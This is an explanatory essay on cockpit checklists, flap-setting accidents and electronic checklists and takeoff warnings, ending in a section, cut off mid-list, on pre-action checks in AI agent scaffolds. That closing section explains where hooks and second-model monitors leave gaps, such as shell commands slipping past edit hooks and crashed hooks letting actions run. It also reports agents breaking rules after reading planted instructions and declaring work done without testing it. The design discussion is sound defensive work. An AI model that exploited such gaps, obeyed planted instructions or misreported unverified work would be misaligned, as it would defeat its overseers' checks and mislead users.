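Some of the crews that Degani and Wiener watched had stopped reading the checklist card. At night, a few pilots took the card out of its slot but never turned on a light to read it. Others, by day as well as at night, touched the card, left it in its slot, and recited the list from memory.

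Berman saw pilots recite a checklist from memory 17 times on his 60 flights, and nobody corrected any of them. Dismukes and Berman explain that a practised list becomes fast and almost effortless to recite, so reading it item by item feels slow and clumsy, often when the crew is in a hurry.

Pilots can skip looking just as easily. In some cockpits in the 1990 study, the pilot reading the checklist never looked up from the card, so only the pilot answering could have noticed a wrong setting. The pilot answering often replied as soon as he heard the item, especially during a busy approach, so when the reader didn't look up either, neither pilot checked the setting.

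Some pilots seem to have known that their answers were unreliable. They answered the whole list, then went back over the controls to check their answers. Several of the pilots interviewed also ran a private checklist from memory just before takeoff. Degani and Wiener point out that these habits work only when there is spare time and nothing interrupts.

In other crews, the reader called out several items together, and the other pilot gave a string of answers. This saves a few seconds, but the pilot answering has to remember what was asked, and the reader has trouble matching each answer to a control. Degani and Wiener note that Swain and Guttmann found the same habit among nuclear plant operators, who carried out several steps and then ticked them all off at once.

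Pilots also drift from the standard wording. Degani and Wiener heard "fuel, we are OK", which gives the pilot reading the checklist no number to compare with the gauge. They also saw pilots give a thumbs-up instead of a spoken answer. Some pilots found the standard phrases cumbersome, and others wanted to sound distinctive or show how competent they were.

### The flap check at Dallas

Delta Air Lines Flight 1141, a Boeing 727 carrying 108 people, crashed on takeoff from Dallas-Fort Worth on 31 August 1988, killing 14 of them. In the three-person cockpit crew, the second officer (flight engineer) read the checklist and the first officer answered the flap item.

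The pilots had chatted with a flight attendant for 13 minutes just before takeoff, according to NTSB documents described in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). When they got early clearance onto the runway, they still had to do the last part of the Taxi checklist, including "flaps".

The NTSB's 1989 accident report, which Degani and Wiener quote, describes "a distinct difference" in how the crew ran the checklist after that clearance. The investigators thought the first and second officers were hurrying to avoid a delay on the runway. When the second officer read out "flaps", the first officer replied, "fifteen fifteen green light".

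This was the proper answer, and it covered the flap handle, the flap indicator and the slat light. But the crew had not extended the flaps or the slats. After the crash, investigators found the flaps and the flap handle in the retracted position, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported.

The NTSB timed the exchange on the cockpit recording and found less than a second between the call and the answer. Dismukes and Berman write that a pilot must look at an item for at least about 0.3 seconds to take it in properly. Reading the handle, the indicator and the light would therefore take at least 0.9 seconds, plus the time to move the eyes between them. The first officer almost certainly did not check all three after he heard the item.

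He knew which item was coming, so he may have glanced at them beforehand and seen what he expected to see, or he may not have looked at all. The timing fits both explanations. Neither of the other two crew members corrected him, and the takeoff configuration warning, which should have alerted the crew to the mistake, did not sound.

Delta conceded in July 1989 that its crew's failure to set the flaps and slats had led to the crash. That September the NTSB voted 4 to 1 to blame the captain, the first officer and the failed warning system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). The board found that Delta had contributed by failing to modify its procedures, checklists and training.

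Rushing probably contributed to the false answer, since the crew's manner changed when the clearance came. Laboratory research that Degani and Wiener cite also shows that people make more errors when they respond faster. But unhurried crews give false answers of this kind too, so time pressure cannot be the whole explanation.

### Why pilots see the usual setting

Many of the 15 pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said they had at some time looked at an item in the wrong position, seen it as correct, and answered accordingly. A pilot might look at a flap handle set to zero and call "flaps 5", because at that point in the checklist the handle had always been at 5.

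Degani and Wiener explain this with the idea of a mental model. Someone who repeats a task many times learns what it normally looks like, and can then do it faster and with less attention. But the model can also make them see what they expect instead of what is there. Degani and Wiener compare this to driving a familiar road and realizing that you paid no conscious attention to the last few miles.

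Some invented numbers show why a glance is so weak against experience. Suppose that a pilot has found the flaps correctly set on 999 of every 1,000 checks. Suppose also that a hurried glance is 20 times as likely to give the impression "up" when the flaps really are up as when they are set. If the glance gives that impression, the odds that the flaps are set are still:

999 : 20, or about 50 to 1

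A pilot who trusted experience over the glance would be right about 98 percent of the time. The pilot should change their mind only after a much better look, with evidence strong enough to outweigh odds of 999 to 1. People do not do this calculation in their heads, but it suggests why relying on expectation usually works for pilots, and why it fails in the rare case that the checklist is meant to catch.

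Two people can also make the same mistake because both see what they expect to see. In one report to NASA, a tow bar broke during pushback because the aircraft's nose wheel steering was under hydraulic pressure. During the checklist, the second officer had said that a valve connecting two hydraulic systems was closed. The captain then told the ground crew that the valve was closed and the system depressurized, but the valve was open and the system was still under pressure. The only suggestion from the pilot who wrote the report was that crews look at that switch and gauge before every departure and come to expect "closed and zero".

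A pilot can make a similar error without looking at all, by answering from the memory of having set the switch a minute ago. Dismukes and Berman warn that this memory may come from an earlier flight, perhaps one only a few hours before. Written procedures often do not specify whether pilots should look again or answer from memory. Pilots can answer a few items only from memory, such as whether the ground crew has signalled that its equipment is clear.

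### How often answers failed

In 43 cases on the 60 flights, a pilot answered without looking, answered before looking, or said an item was correct when it was not. Berman and Dismukes describe a captain who answered "closed" to the item "doors" while looking down at his flight bag. The aft cargo door was open, and the first officer caught the mistake. Another captain looked straight at a switch that was off and answered "on". The switch controlled the air supply from the auxiliary power unit, a small engine used mainly on the ground.

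Dismukes and Berman counted 117 required answers per flight at one airline. If the other two airlines were similar, the crews gave about 7,000 answers, and Berman saw this kind of problem in about one in 160. That is much rarer than the accounts in the 1990 study suggest. Checklists may have improved since then, as Dismukes and Berman believed. But Berman could judge only by which way pilots' heads were turned, so he would have missed a pilot who faced the panel without registering what it showed, unless the answer was also wrong.

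Crews corrected few of these mistakes, or of checklist deviations in general:

| Checklist deviation | Recorded | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Flow skipped and list used as read-do | 48 | 1 |
| Answered without looking, before looking or wrongly | 43 | 7 |
| Item omitted, incomplete or done wrongly | 42 | 6 |
| Checklist started at a poor time | 31 | 4 |
| Checklist recited from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Checklist not started | 13 | 10 |
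| **All** | **194** | **28 (14%)** |

Ten of the 28 corrections were of checklists that nobody had called for. Without those, the correction rate falls from 14 percent to about 10 percent. Of the 899 deviations of all kinds, someone corrected 161, or 18 percent. Berman made 11 of those corrections himself, because he had to speak up if he saw a significant risk.

Dismukes and Berman cite higher figures from other researchers. Crews caught 36 percent of errors in a study of airline flights, and detected and dealt with 63 percent in a simulator study. Part of the gap is probably because Berman recorded even trivial deviations, which a sensible colleague might let pass. The low rate is therefore weaker evidence of careless monitoring than it first appears.

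### Not noticing and not speaking up

The pilot monitoring is supposed to catch the mistakes of the pilot flying. Captains corrected 27.9 percent of first officers' deviations when they were monitoring, while first officers corrected 12.1 percent of captains' deviations. These percentages cover all kinds of deviations, not just wrong checklist answers.

Berman could not tell whether first officers missed the captain's mistakes or noticed them and kept quiet. Both look the same from the seat behind, and he did not interview the crews about their deviations afterwards. The NTSB found in 1994 that poor monitoring or challenging had played a part in 84 percent of the major US airline accidents it attributed to crew error, but the accident reports did not contain enough information to separate failures to notice from failures to speak up.

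In simulator studies that Dismukes and Berman cite, captains challenged first officers more often than the reverse, and tended to give commands where first officers hinted. First officers were also less likely to mention an error if it would embarrass the captain. But when researchers asked pilots of both ranks why they had not challenged an error, the most common reason was that they had noticed it and thought it too minor to need action, followed by not having noticed it. Pilots clearly fail both to notice errors and to challenge those they notice, although when explaining their own silence they may prefer calling an error minor to admitting that they were reluctant to raise it.

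One result from the 60 flights is hard to explain by deference alone. When the pilot flying could have corrected the pilot monitoring, captains and first officers both did so less than 10 percent of the time, with no clear difference between them. If rank alone kept first officers quiet, they should have made fewer corrections than captains here too. The pilot flying may be too busy to catch many mistakes, which would hide any effect of rank. Captains and first officers may also make different kinds of mistakes when they fly, some of them easier to notice.

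Staying silent can also be reasonable. A first officer who points out every harmless slip may make the cockpit tense, and a captain who does so may discourage the first officer from speaking at all. Some pilots find a tactful way to correct a slip. On one flight, the captain skipped the departure briefing. When the first officer read out the checklist item for briefings, the captain replied, "Got any questions?" The first officer said he would like a briefing and gave one himself, and the captain then added some information.

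Trust can have the same effect as deference. Degani and Wiener quote a report about a first officer who was distracted by a call from the tower and forgot to read the flap item. The crew took off with the flaps up. The captain said they were behind schedule and he had become a little complacent because his first officer was "highly competent".

### Answers that are harder to give from memory

Degani and Wiener's fourth guideline is that a pilot answering a checklist item should state its position or value, not just "checked" or "set". One crew, tired and rushed late at night, still had the markers on their airspeed indicators set to the speeds from their last landing. When they reached that item before takeoff, both pilots looked at the markers and saw a familiar arrangement, and one replied "checked and set". They found the mistake during the takeoff roll. The pilot who reported it suggested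 reading the speeds aloud, which takes no longer.

Reading out a number should work well for takeoff speeds and altimeter settings, which change from flight to flight. It helps less with flaps, because a crew that nearly always uses the same setting can recite it from memory. The first officers on Flight 1141 and at Madrid both gave values, as the guideline requires. The guideline specifies "the desired status or the value", although the main text of the 1990 report specifies the actual one. The error in both accidents was reciting the desired status. Northwest's procedure for the MD-82 was stronger as written, because the captain had to read the flap indicator and compare it with the first officer's call before answering.

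The fifth guideline recommends touching each control or display during the check. Touching the item directs the eye to the right place and keeps it there. Berman saw a first officer point to each overhead switch as he called it out. This drew both pilots' attention to the switch and slowed the checklist slightly. Some airlines already required a similar step for a new altitude, with one pilot pointing to the number and the other confirming it aloud.

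At Dallas, reaching for the flap handle would have taken the first officer longer than answering did, but he might have felt that it was in the wrong place. The handle's position shows only what the crew has commanded, not where the flaps are. Pilots could also come to touch the handle out of habit without checking its position, as some had touched the checklist card without taking it out.

Items that cover several controls cause a different problem. One airline's checklist had the item "hydraulics", with the answer "checked and on". Pilots were supposed to check the pressure gauges on the front panel and the pump switches overhead, but some looked only at the switches. Dismukes and Berman recommend a separate answer for each part, such as "gauges checked and switches on".

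Another item, "pressurization", covered four switches and two kinds of reading, but the answer was only "checked". The airline later changed it to "bleeds and packs", answered "on and auto", which named the switches but still left out the readings. Dismukes and Berman proposed adding an item for the pressurization itself, which the pilot could answer with the pressure difference shown on the gauge. They acknowledged that this would lengthen the list and give crews another item to miss. Separate answers, like the three parts of the Delta answer, make it clearer where to look but don't ensure that the pilot looks.

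None of this helps if the second pilot sees a mistake and says nothing. Dismukes and Berman admired captains who told a new first officer before the flight that they expected to make errors and wanted to hear about them. This gives the first officer permission to speak and makes a correction less embarrassing for both. Dismukes and Berman also mention Besco's (1995) proposal for a fixed series of increasingly forceful challenges, from a probing question to an emergency warning, so that a first officer who gets no response knows what to say next.

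All these remedies rest mostly on observation and reasoning. Dismukes and Berman wrote that experiments were still needed to test them, and Berman and Dismukes called the difference between the ranks a "stubborn problem" with no known solution. Separate answers and touching require little enough that an airline can adopt them on that evidence, provided the list stays short. Training people to speak up requires more, and its value depends on how many errors the second pilot notices.

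Simulator training could measure that and teach the skill at the same time. Dismukes and Berman suggest that an instructor quietly ask one pilot to make a deliberate mistake for the other to catch. They also suggest recording eye movements to show how long pilots look at each item. If the instructor then asked the second pilot what he or she had seen, the answer would help show whether the pilot had missed the mistake or noticed it and said nothing. The exercise would also give pilots feedback they almost never get on regular flights, where the flaps are nearly always set and so an answer given without looking is nearly always correct.

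## Electronic checklists and takeoff warnings

If a first officer gives the flap setting as "eleven" while the flaps are up, a device wired to the flaps can detect the error, but a paper checklist cannot. Manufacturers have built devices that mark the crew's place on a list, store the items a pilot has skipped, or sense the positions of the controls. The takeoff configuration warning also senses the controls, but it works separately from the checklist and sounds only if it detects a mistake.

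### From the paper card to the sensed list

A paper card doesn't show which items the crew has done or postponed. Observers from a University of Texas project found at least one checklist error on 18 percent of more than 7,000 flights, according to Business & Commercial Aviation (2012). Berman's count was much higher, probably because he recorded even trivial deviations.

The simplest improvement on a checklist card is a marker for the current item. Degani and Wiener described a scroll used on US Air Force transports such as the C-130, with the checklist on a narrow strip of paper between two reels. The pilot turns the reels to bring each item to a line across a small window. After an interruption, the line still marks the place, so the pilot doesn't need to keep a thumb there as on a card. But if the pilot scrolls past an item, intending to do it later, the device gives no reminder to return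 to it.

One major US airline solved this problem for its Before Takeoff and Landing checklists with panels that kept postponed items in view. On one type, the pilot moved a plastic slide over the name of each completed item, leaving only the unfinished ones visible. On another, the pilot used a switch beside each completed item to turn off the light behind its name.

Computer screens can do the same for every checklist. An item changes colour when the pilot marks it complete, while skipped items keep their original colour. Most of the systems that Degani and Wiener reviewed in 1990 did not let the crew open the next task-checklist until they had dealt with the skipped items. One company's system let the crew move on and then erased the skipped items. One manufacturer used green for completed items, while another used it for unfinished ones.

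With all these devices, the pilot still decides when an item is complete. A pilot who answers "flaps fifteen" out of habit can also move a slide or press a button out of habit, and only a sensor on the control can detect the mistake.

The Airbus A320 was an early airliner with sensed checklists, which detect when an item is done. Before takeoff and landing, its screen lists the critical items and clears each one as the crew completes it. Airbus programmed only those two lists, and crews read the others from a card. The Boeing 777's electronic checklist, which entered service in the mid-1990s, includes all the normal checklists. A sensed item turns green only when the control is in the required position, and "checklist complete" appears only when every item is done.

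| Device | Omissions it helps prevent | Omissions it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Paper card | Forgetting which items to check | Losing the place, forgetting a postponed item |
| Scroll | Losing the place | Forgetting a postponed item |
| Slides or switches | Losing the place, forgetting a postponed item | Marking an item complete without looking |
| Screen that stores skipped items | The same, and moving on with a list unfinished | Marking an item complete without looking |
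| Sensed list | Marking a sensed item complete when its control is set wrongly | Items without a sensor, lists that nobody opens |

Sensors can detect the position of a switch, but not whether the captain has given a briefing. The checklist compares a control only with its planned setting, so if the crew plans and selects the wrong flap setting for a hot day, the item will still turn green.

Stored information also helps only if the crew can see it. One Boeing crew left San Diego with two doors open. They found out when the cabin did not pressurize and the tower told them that a hatch seemed to be open. The pilot who reported the incident to NASA had cleared the door messages from the screen during a fire warning test. He believed they would reappear automatically after engine start, but pilots had to recall them by hand. He asked other pilots of the same aircraft, and some had the same misconception.

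Electronic checklists have not entirely replaced paper ones. *Commercial Aircraft Electronic Checklists* (Myers, 2016) notes that FAA guidance from 1996 requires aircraft with electronic checklists to carry paper copies too, and that an electrical failure can make the screen unusable. *Development of Guidance on the Design, Presentation and Use of Electronic Checklists* (Nicholls and Leathley, 2000), a study for the UK regulator, calls for the two versions to work alike so that pilots don't have to work differently when a screen fails. It does not prescribe one design, because the best choice often depends on the aircraft and the airline.

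### What the simulator tests found

In an early experiment summarized by Degani and Wiener, Rouse and Rouse (1980) compared a paper checklist with a computer that dimmed each completed item on its screen. People using the computer made fewer errors and finished sooner. Rouse, Rouse and Hammer (1982) then compared paper with a sensed list in a flight simulator, using both normal and abnormal procedures. People made significantly fewer errors with the sensed list but took significantly longer. The researchers expected training or a better keyboard to remove the delay. According to Myers, Boeing later found 46 percent fewer errors with an electronic checklist than with paper in an unpublished simulator study.

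NASA's comparison raised a different concern, that automating more of the checking might lead the crew to check less themselves. Palmer and Degani (1991), in *Electronic Checklists: Evaluation of Two Levels of Automation*, tested two sensed lists against paper. Segal (1994), *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*, reused the experiment's video recordings and gives the fullest account of it.

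Twenty-four pilots from one US airline formed 12 crews, four for each kind of checklist. After a day of training they flew a series of short flights in a simulator of an advanced twin-engine airliner. The checklists worked as follows:

- **Paper.** The crew read the normal checklist from a card.
- **Manual-sensed.** The pilot touched each item on the screen, and the computer then checked the control. The item turned amber if the control was not set.
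- **Automatic-sensed.** The computer checked all the items it could sense, about 70 percent of them, as soon as the pilot opened the list. Those already complete appeared in green, and the pilot dealt only with the rest.

Crews using the automatic list finished the After Start checklist significantly faster than either of the other groups, and the Taxi checklist significantly faster than the manual-sensed group.

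Just after takeoff on the last flight, the crew received an engine fire warning that lasted nine seconds, and both engines then lost performance. The right engine was in much worse condition and produced very little thrust. However, one of the four paper crews, two of the four manual-sensed crews and three of the four automatic-sensed crews shut down the left engine, which the researchers counted as an error. One of the automatic-sensed crews restarted it immediately. Crews also discussed fewer items of information as the checklists became more automatic. Mosier and colleagues, who analysed these decisions, warned that crews may gather less information if a checklist encourages them to rely on the system state it displays instead of the system's own indications.

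The pattern is worrying, but the groups were tiny. If the type of checklist made no difference and four of the eight crews in the paper and automatic groups were going to shut down the engine, at least three of those four would be in the automatic group 24 percent of the time by chance.

On the same flights, however, an experienced pilot who sat in the cockpit rated the automatic-sensed crews highest for communication and decision making, at 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for the paper crews and 3.8 for the manual-sensed crews. Two former captains who later rated the videos found no consistent difference, but they gave nearly everyone a 3. Segal concluded that the rating scales were too crude to settle the matter.

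The result has since circulated without its sample size. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reported that 25 percent of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 percent of crews with "auto-sensing equipment". These figures match the NASA experiment's one crew in four and three crews in four, and almost certainly describe the same eight crews.

The same article describes separate trials by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message on the alerting display. Afterwards they said such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. These trials are better evidence that pilots may act on a false indication even when they know they should look for confirmation, although the trials involved an alert rather than a checklist.

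A false tick on a checklist would be harder to notice, because it gives the crew no reason to act. The closest result from the NASA experiment is that pilots detected fewer subsystem failures with an electronic checklist than with paper, according to *Aircrew Performance during Emergency Conditions*, a later study of naval aircrew that cites Palmer and Degani. The pilots may have missed the failures because they accepted a green item as proof that a system was working, or because the screen took up their attention, so the finding does not show how often pilots trust a wrong tick.

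Segal's analysis suggests a reason to keep the pilots physically involved. When the pilot flying looked across at the other pilot's checklist display, the other pilot was touching it 72 percent of the time in the automatic group and 60 percent in the manual group, but only 12.5 percent in the paper group. A hand moving towards a screen seems to draw the attention of the pilot flying, much as pointing at a switch does. A fully automatic checklist would remove most of those movements.

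### Boorman's count of preventable accidents

Simulator errors are only a proxy for accidents. In *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists*, Boorman (2001) tried to estimate how many real accidents an electronic checklist would have prevented. He worked for Boeing, which had put such a checklist on the 777.

Boorman searched for accidents between late 1978 and 2001 involving Western-built jets with at least 100 seats, or cargo aircraft of similar size, and two-pilot cockpits. From several hundred he chose 81 for close analysis. Two Boeing employees, a 777 instructor and an expert on the design of electronic checklists, then estimated two probabilities for each accident. The first was the chance that the crew had made a checklist error. It was 1 if the record clearly documented an error, between 0.40 and 0.75 if an error was probable, and 0 if another explanation was equally plausible. The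 second was the chance that an electronic list would have prevented the accident, assuming that the crew had made the error. Multiplying them gave the credit for that accident:

credit = chance of a checklist error × chance that the list would have prevented the accident

For example, a probable error rated 0.6 and a prevention chance of 0.8 would count as 0.48 of an accident. Boorman added up the credits for three designs.

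| Design | Accidents prevented (estimate) | Share of the 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic list with no connection to the aircraft's systems | 8.3 | 10% |
| Sensed list, as on the 777 | 15.2 | 19% |
| Sensed list with an alert if the Takeoff or Landing checklist is incomplete | 19.5 | 24% |

Connecting the list to the aircraft nearly doubled the estimate. The third design, which did not exist in 2001, added the alert because the 777's list did nothing to stop a crew from taking off without opening a checklist. According to Myers, Boeing has since added the alert to its later aircraft.

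In the Detroit accident, the crew missed the Taxi checklist and went on to the Before Takeoff items. The 777's system always displays the next unfinished list, so it would have shown the Taxi checklist instead, with the flaps item incomplete. Boorman thought it "highly probable" that this would have prevented the crash. That seems right if the first officer had looked at the screen, but a pilot who recited the items from memory would not have seen the unfinished checklist.

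In a less serious accident, at Houston in 1996, the captain of a DC-9 read the In-Range checklist, used before the approach, but skipped one item, setting the hydraulic pumps to high. The landing gear and flaps then failed to extend normally. The crew continued the approach far above normal speed and landed with the wheels up, but everyone got out safely. An electronic checklist would have kept its marker on the skipped item.

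Boorman acknowledged that the two analysts were "not unbiased" and that no experiment had verified their probabilities. He also thought the search had probably missed some accidents, so the number of preventable ones could be higher.

A more basic limitation is that the method leaves out accidents that an electronic checklist might cause, such as one in which a crew trusts an item wrongly ticked as complete. It therefore estimates gross rather than net benefit. The estimate supports the view that sensing and alerts prevent more omissions than a list on a screen alone, but the exact numbers deserve little weight.

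### How a takeoff configuration warning works

Crews still taxi out with the wrong flap setting. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) described a search of NASA's incident database that found numerous reports of airline crews failing to set the flaps properly for takeoff. In one report, a DC-9 crew faced much the same combination of events as the Detroit crew. Weather had delayed them by almost an hour, and the controller then gave them an unexpected runway and told them that the recorded bulletin had changed.

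Section 25.703 of both the US and European certification standards requires large airliners to have a takeoff warning. It must sound automatically early in the takeoff run if the flaps, slats, spoilers or pitch trim are in an unsafe position. The European standard also requires it to sound if the parking brake is still on.

On an aircraft such as the MD-80, the alarm sounds only if three conditions are true at once:

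1. The aircraft is on the ground. A switch in the nose gear detects the weight on the wheels and energizes a set of relays, which pass the signal to other systems.
2. The crew has advanced the thrust levers for takeoff.
3. At least one critical control is outside its takeoff range.

The unit that produces the sound also needs power. If the power or any of these signals is missing, the horn stays silent, just as it does when the flaps are set correctly, so the crew cannot tell from the silence that the warning has failed. A sensed checklist can be safer because a missing signal can leave an item visibly unfinished. In the NASA simulator, items that the computer could not sense stayed white, and a pilot still had to deal with them.

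Five takeoffs with retracted flaps show how differently the warning can fail:

| Takeoff | What is known about the silence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Elmendorf, 1968 | In cold air, the engines reached takeoff power before the levers triggered the horn | Nothing important |
| Detroit, 1987 | The warning unit had no electrical power | Why the power was missing |
| Dallas, 1988 | The system had an intermittent fault | Whether that fault silenced it on this takeoff |
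| Lanzarote, 2007 | An open circuit breaker kept the warning in flight mode | Nothing important |
| Madrid, 2008 | The warning did not sound | Which part failed |

Investigators traced the Detroit warning failure to a loss of power through one circuit breaker, but the NTSB could not determine why the current had stopped. At Dallas, the NTSB found an intermittent fault that the last maintenance work had not corrected, and thought the fault could have recurred during the takeoff. Degani and Wiener more firmly described the Dallas failure as a component malfunction.

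### Lanzarote, 2007

The Lanzarote takeoff is the best explained of the later cases because the aircraft survived and the crew could talk to the investigators. The CIAIAC's *Report IN-022/2007* (2009) describes how mechanics in Madrid checked an MD-83's strobe lights overnight. To make the lights flash on the ground, they opened a circuit breaker called K33, which cut off the relays that signal that the aircraft is on the ground. They did not close it again. The takeoff warning works only when the relays give that signal, so it stayed off.

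The crew had several chances to find the fault. Their checklist before engine start required them to look for open breakers and test the takeoff warning, but they didn't do either check before the flight to Lanzarote or the flight after it. The white band that shows when a breaker is open had turned grey from frequent handling. But on both taxis the crew saw several other fault indications, including a stall warning failure light that should have kept the aircraft on the ground. They tried to reset the systems and carried on.

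At Lanzarote, the captain did not ask for the flaps and the first officer did not set them. The first officer had lost his usual cue during a radio exchange about which aircraft should taxi first, and he ran the checklists from memory. The aircraft lifted off with 140 passengers and stalled. It rolled 63 degrees to the right and 60 to the left, and the rolling stopped only when the speed passed 200 knots. The crew returned to the airport, and nobody was hurt.

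Mechanics had left the same breaker open on the same aircraft the night before. That day's crew saw the same fault indications, returned to the stand, and waited several hours until mechanics found the breaker and closed it. The mechanics then wrote in the logbook that they had found damaged wires. They later admitted that they had made up the damage to explain the delay. The false entry hid the cause, and the mistake happened again that night.

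The case also helps narrow down what failed at Madrid. An open K33 breaker turns on the temperature probe's heater on the ground, the same problem that had brought the Spanair crew back to the stand. But with K33 open, the flight recorder also runs whenever the aircraft has power, even when it is parked with its engines off. The Madrid recorder was off at the stand, so the breaker was probably closed. A fault in an individual relay could still explain both the hot probe and the takeoff warning's failure to sound, but the investigators could not establish that it did.

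### Testing the warning

Testing the takeoff warning before departure would have exposed the fault at Lanzarote. US investigators opened the same breaker on a similar aircraft on the ground in Washington, and the warning did not work when they tested it.

How often crews run the test matters because nothing else may reveal the fault. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning develops a silent fault once in 10,000 flights, and that the airline tests it every 100 flights. Each fault then lasts for about 50 flights on average, so the warning is dead on about one flight in 200:

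50/10,000 = 1/200

If the crew tests the takeoff warning before every flight, only a fault that appears after the test can go undetected, which happens on at most one flight in 10,000. The test takes a few seconds, but it adds an item that crews can skip, as the Lanzarote crew did twice in a day. An intermittent fault like the one at Dallas may also be absent during the test and return a few minutes later.

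Designers could reduce the dependence on the crew by having the system monitor its own power and signals and turn on a light when either is missing. Someone would still have to act on the light. The Lanzarote crew took off despite several warnings that something was wrong with the aircraft.

### One sound with two meanings

Crews can also misinterpret a working alarm. On the Boeing 737, the same horn warns of a wrong takeoff configuration on the ground and of cabin air that is too thin in flight. In August 2005, a Helios Airways 737 climbed with its pressurization switch in manual. The horn sounded because the cabin air had become too thin, but the crew mistook it for the takeoff warning.

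In the Flight Safety Foundation's reconstruction of the climb, the captain hears what he thinks is the takeoff warning and wonders why it is sounding now. Then a caution light indicates a problem with the equipment cooling fan, and he leaves his seat to look for the circuit breakers. Nobody can know exactly what he was thinking, but the sequence shows how a second, more specific indication can draw attention away from a more urgent one.

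In principle, the crew could have worked out what the horn meant, because the takeoff warning does not operate in flight, but the lack of oxygen was already affecting their judgement. Pilots may also associate the horn mainly with takeoff, since they test the takeoff warning on the ground and hear it when a flap setting is wrong. Frequent tests of a shared horn could strengthen that association.

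Boeing later gave the 737 separate lights for takeoff configuration and cabin altitude, and the FAA ordered airlines to fit them to earlier aircraft. A distinct sound or a spoken message would also reach a pilot who is looking elsewhere.

Even on the ground, a single horn for several controls can confuse a crew. In one report to NASA that Segal quotes, a first officer adjusted the trim during the takeoff run because the nose was rising early, which set off the takeoff warning at high speed. The captain had been watching a light aircraft ahead and did not know about the trim, so he began to reduce power. The other two crew members told him what had happened and that it was too late to stop, and they took off safely. A message naming the trim would have shown him the cause as soon as the horn sounded.

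## How checks before an action are built into AI agents

An AI model writes out an action and the scaffold then carries it out, so a developer can add a check between those two steps. When a pilot moves the wrong switch, the aircraft responds at once, and a checklist can only find the mistake afterwards.

For an agent that handles an airline's bookings, the loop works like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, a description of the available tools, and the conversation so far.
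2. The model proposes its next step. This can be a message to the customer or a tool call, which names a tool and its inputs, such as "cancel reservation" and a booking number.
3. The scaffold sends the message or runs the tool, and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The scaffold sends the longer conversation back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

Many scaffolds run a tool call as soon as the model proposes it, according to *Think Before You Act* (2026), which introduces a checking system called JevAct. A pre-action checklist belongs after the model proposes a call and before the scaffold runs it. Developers also use weaker checks, in which the model checks itself while it works out its proposal.

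| Where the check sits | Who starts it | Who answers it | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the instructions | The model, if it follows the text | The same model | The conversation so far |
| To-do list | The model | The same model | Its own account of what it has done |
| Second model | The scaffold | The second model | Whatever the scaffold passes on |
| Code | The scaffold | A program | The proposed call, and any files or records the program reads |

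### Checks that the model runs on itself

The easiest check to add is a sentence in the model's instructions. Agentpedia, a website about AI agents, reproduces a Google template with an instruction to plan and reason before every tool call and every reply. Nothing enforces this instruction, so the model has to apply it and then judge its plan from the same conversation that produced the plan.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and a coding agent called Claude Code, warns developers that a model performs worse as its conversation gets longer and may start "forgetting" earlier instructions. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) adds that Claude usually obeys a written prohibition, but may break it in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or after reading a file in which someone has planted other instructions. Anthropic recommends using code rather than written instructions to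 prevent anything that must never happen.

Instruction files also grow much as airline checklists do. Anthropic describes shared files that every team adds rules to and nobody deletes rules from, and warns that the extra lines make Claude follow the rules that matter less reliably. It advises keeping such a file under 200 lines and giving it an owner.

A to-do list gives the model a written record of its steps. Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* suggests that developers write a list for complicated jobs and have the model copy it into its reply and tick off each step. In one example for filling in a PDF form, the third of five steps is to run a program that validates the planned entries.

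In cockpit terms this is a read-do list, because it directs the work. A tick shows only that the model marked a step as done. The validation program's output is better evidence, because the program checks the file itself. Anthropic writes that clear steps keep Claude from skipping validation, but gives no figures to support this.

Developers are already dropping to-do lists for newer models. Anthropic now provides its list tools by default only for Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models, because later ones keep track of multi-step work without a written list. In its guide to GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI tells developers to remove requests for an upfront plan or status updates, because such requests can make the model stop before it has finished. These lists and plans organize work, and a model that can remember its steps without them may still misjudge whether a step is done.

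Trivedy (2026), in *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*, found that kind of misjudgement in a coding agent at the software company LangChain. Most often, the agent wrote a solution, reread its code, decided it looked right, and stopped without testing it. The team changed the scaffold (often called a harness) to intercept the agent when it tries to finish and remind it to verify its work against the task. The scaffold now starts the check, but the same model still carries it out.

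The agent's score on 89 coding tasks rose from 52.8 to 66.5 percent. But the team also changed the instructions and the amount of reasoning, so nobody knows how much the reminder contributed. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026) call this a common trap, where developers see an overall score move by a few points without knowing why.

### Checks that the scaffold runs

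In Claude Code, a developer can register a hook, a small program that the scaffold runs before any tool call of a chosen type. According to Anthropic's guide, the hook receives the tool's name and inputs. If the hook rejects the call, the scaffold cancels it and sends the model the reason. One sample hook blocks edits to a list of protected files.

Hooks do not rely on the model to start them, but they can still miss changes or fail. A hook that covers only the file-editing tools will miss a file that the model changes with a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system. If a hook crashes, the scaffold normally carries out the action unless the developer has set it to block the action. Takeoff warnings had a similar weakness when they lost power, although a crashed hook at least produces an error message.

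A program cannot easily determine whether the user wanted an action, so some scaffolds use a second model to judge this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system. Read-only actions and edits to files inside the project run without a check. For most others, including shell commands, a second model checks the proposed action against the user's requests and more than 20 rules about what to block.

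The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the second model to approve an action, and Anthropic found that the check worked better this way. Two pilots checking each other are much less independent than these two models.

However, the second model cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. Anthropic has since filled one gap of this kind. The scaffold now shows the second model the current state of the files before a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

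### JevAct step by step

JevAct combines a program with a second model. It can run a few generic checks without a written policy, but where there is one, such as an airline's rules on cancellations, it prepares its checklist from that policy before the agent starts work. For each tool that can make a write call, Claude Opus 4.6 reads the policy and writes:

- yes/no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed the cancellation
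- a logical rule that combines the answers, because, for example, any one of four conditions is enough to allow a cancellation
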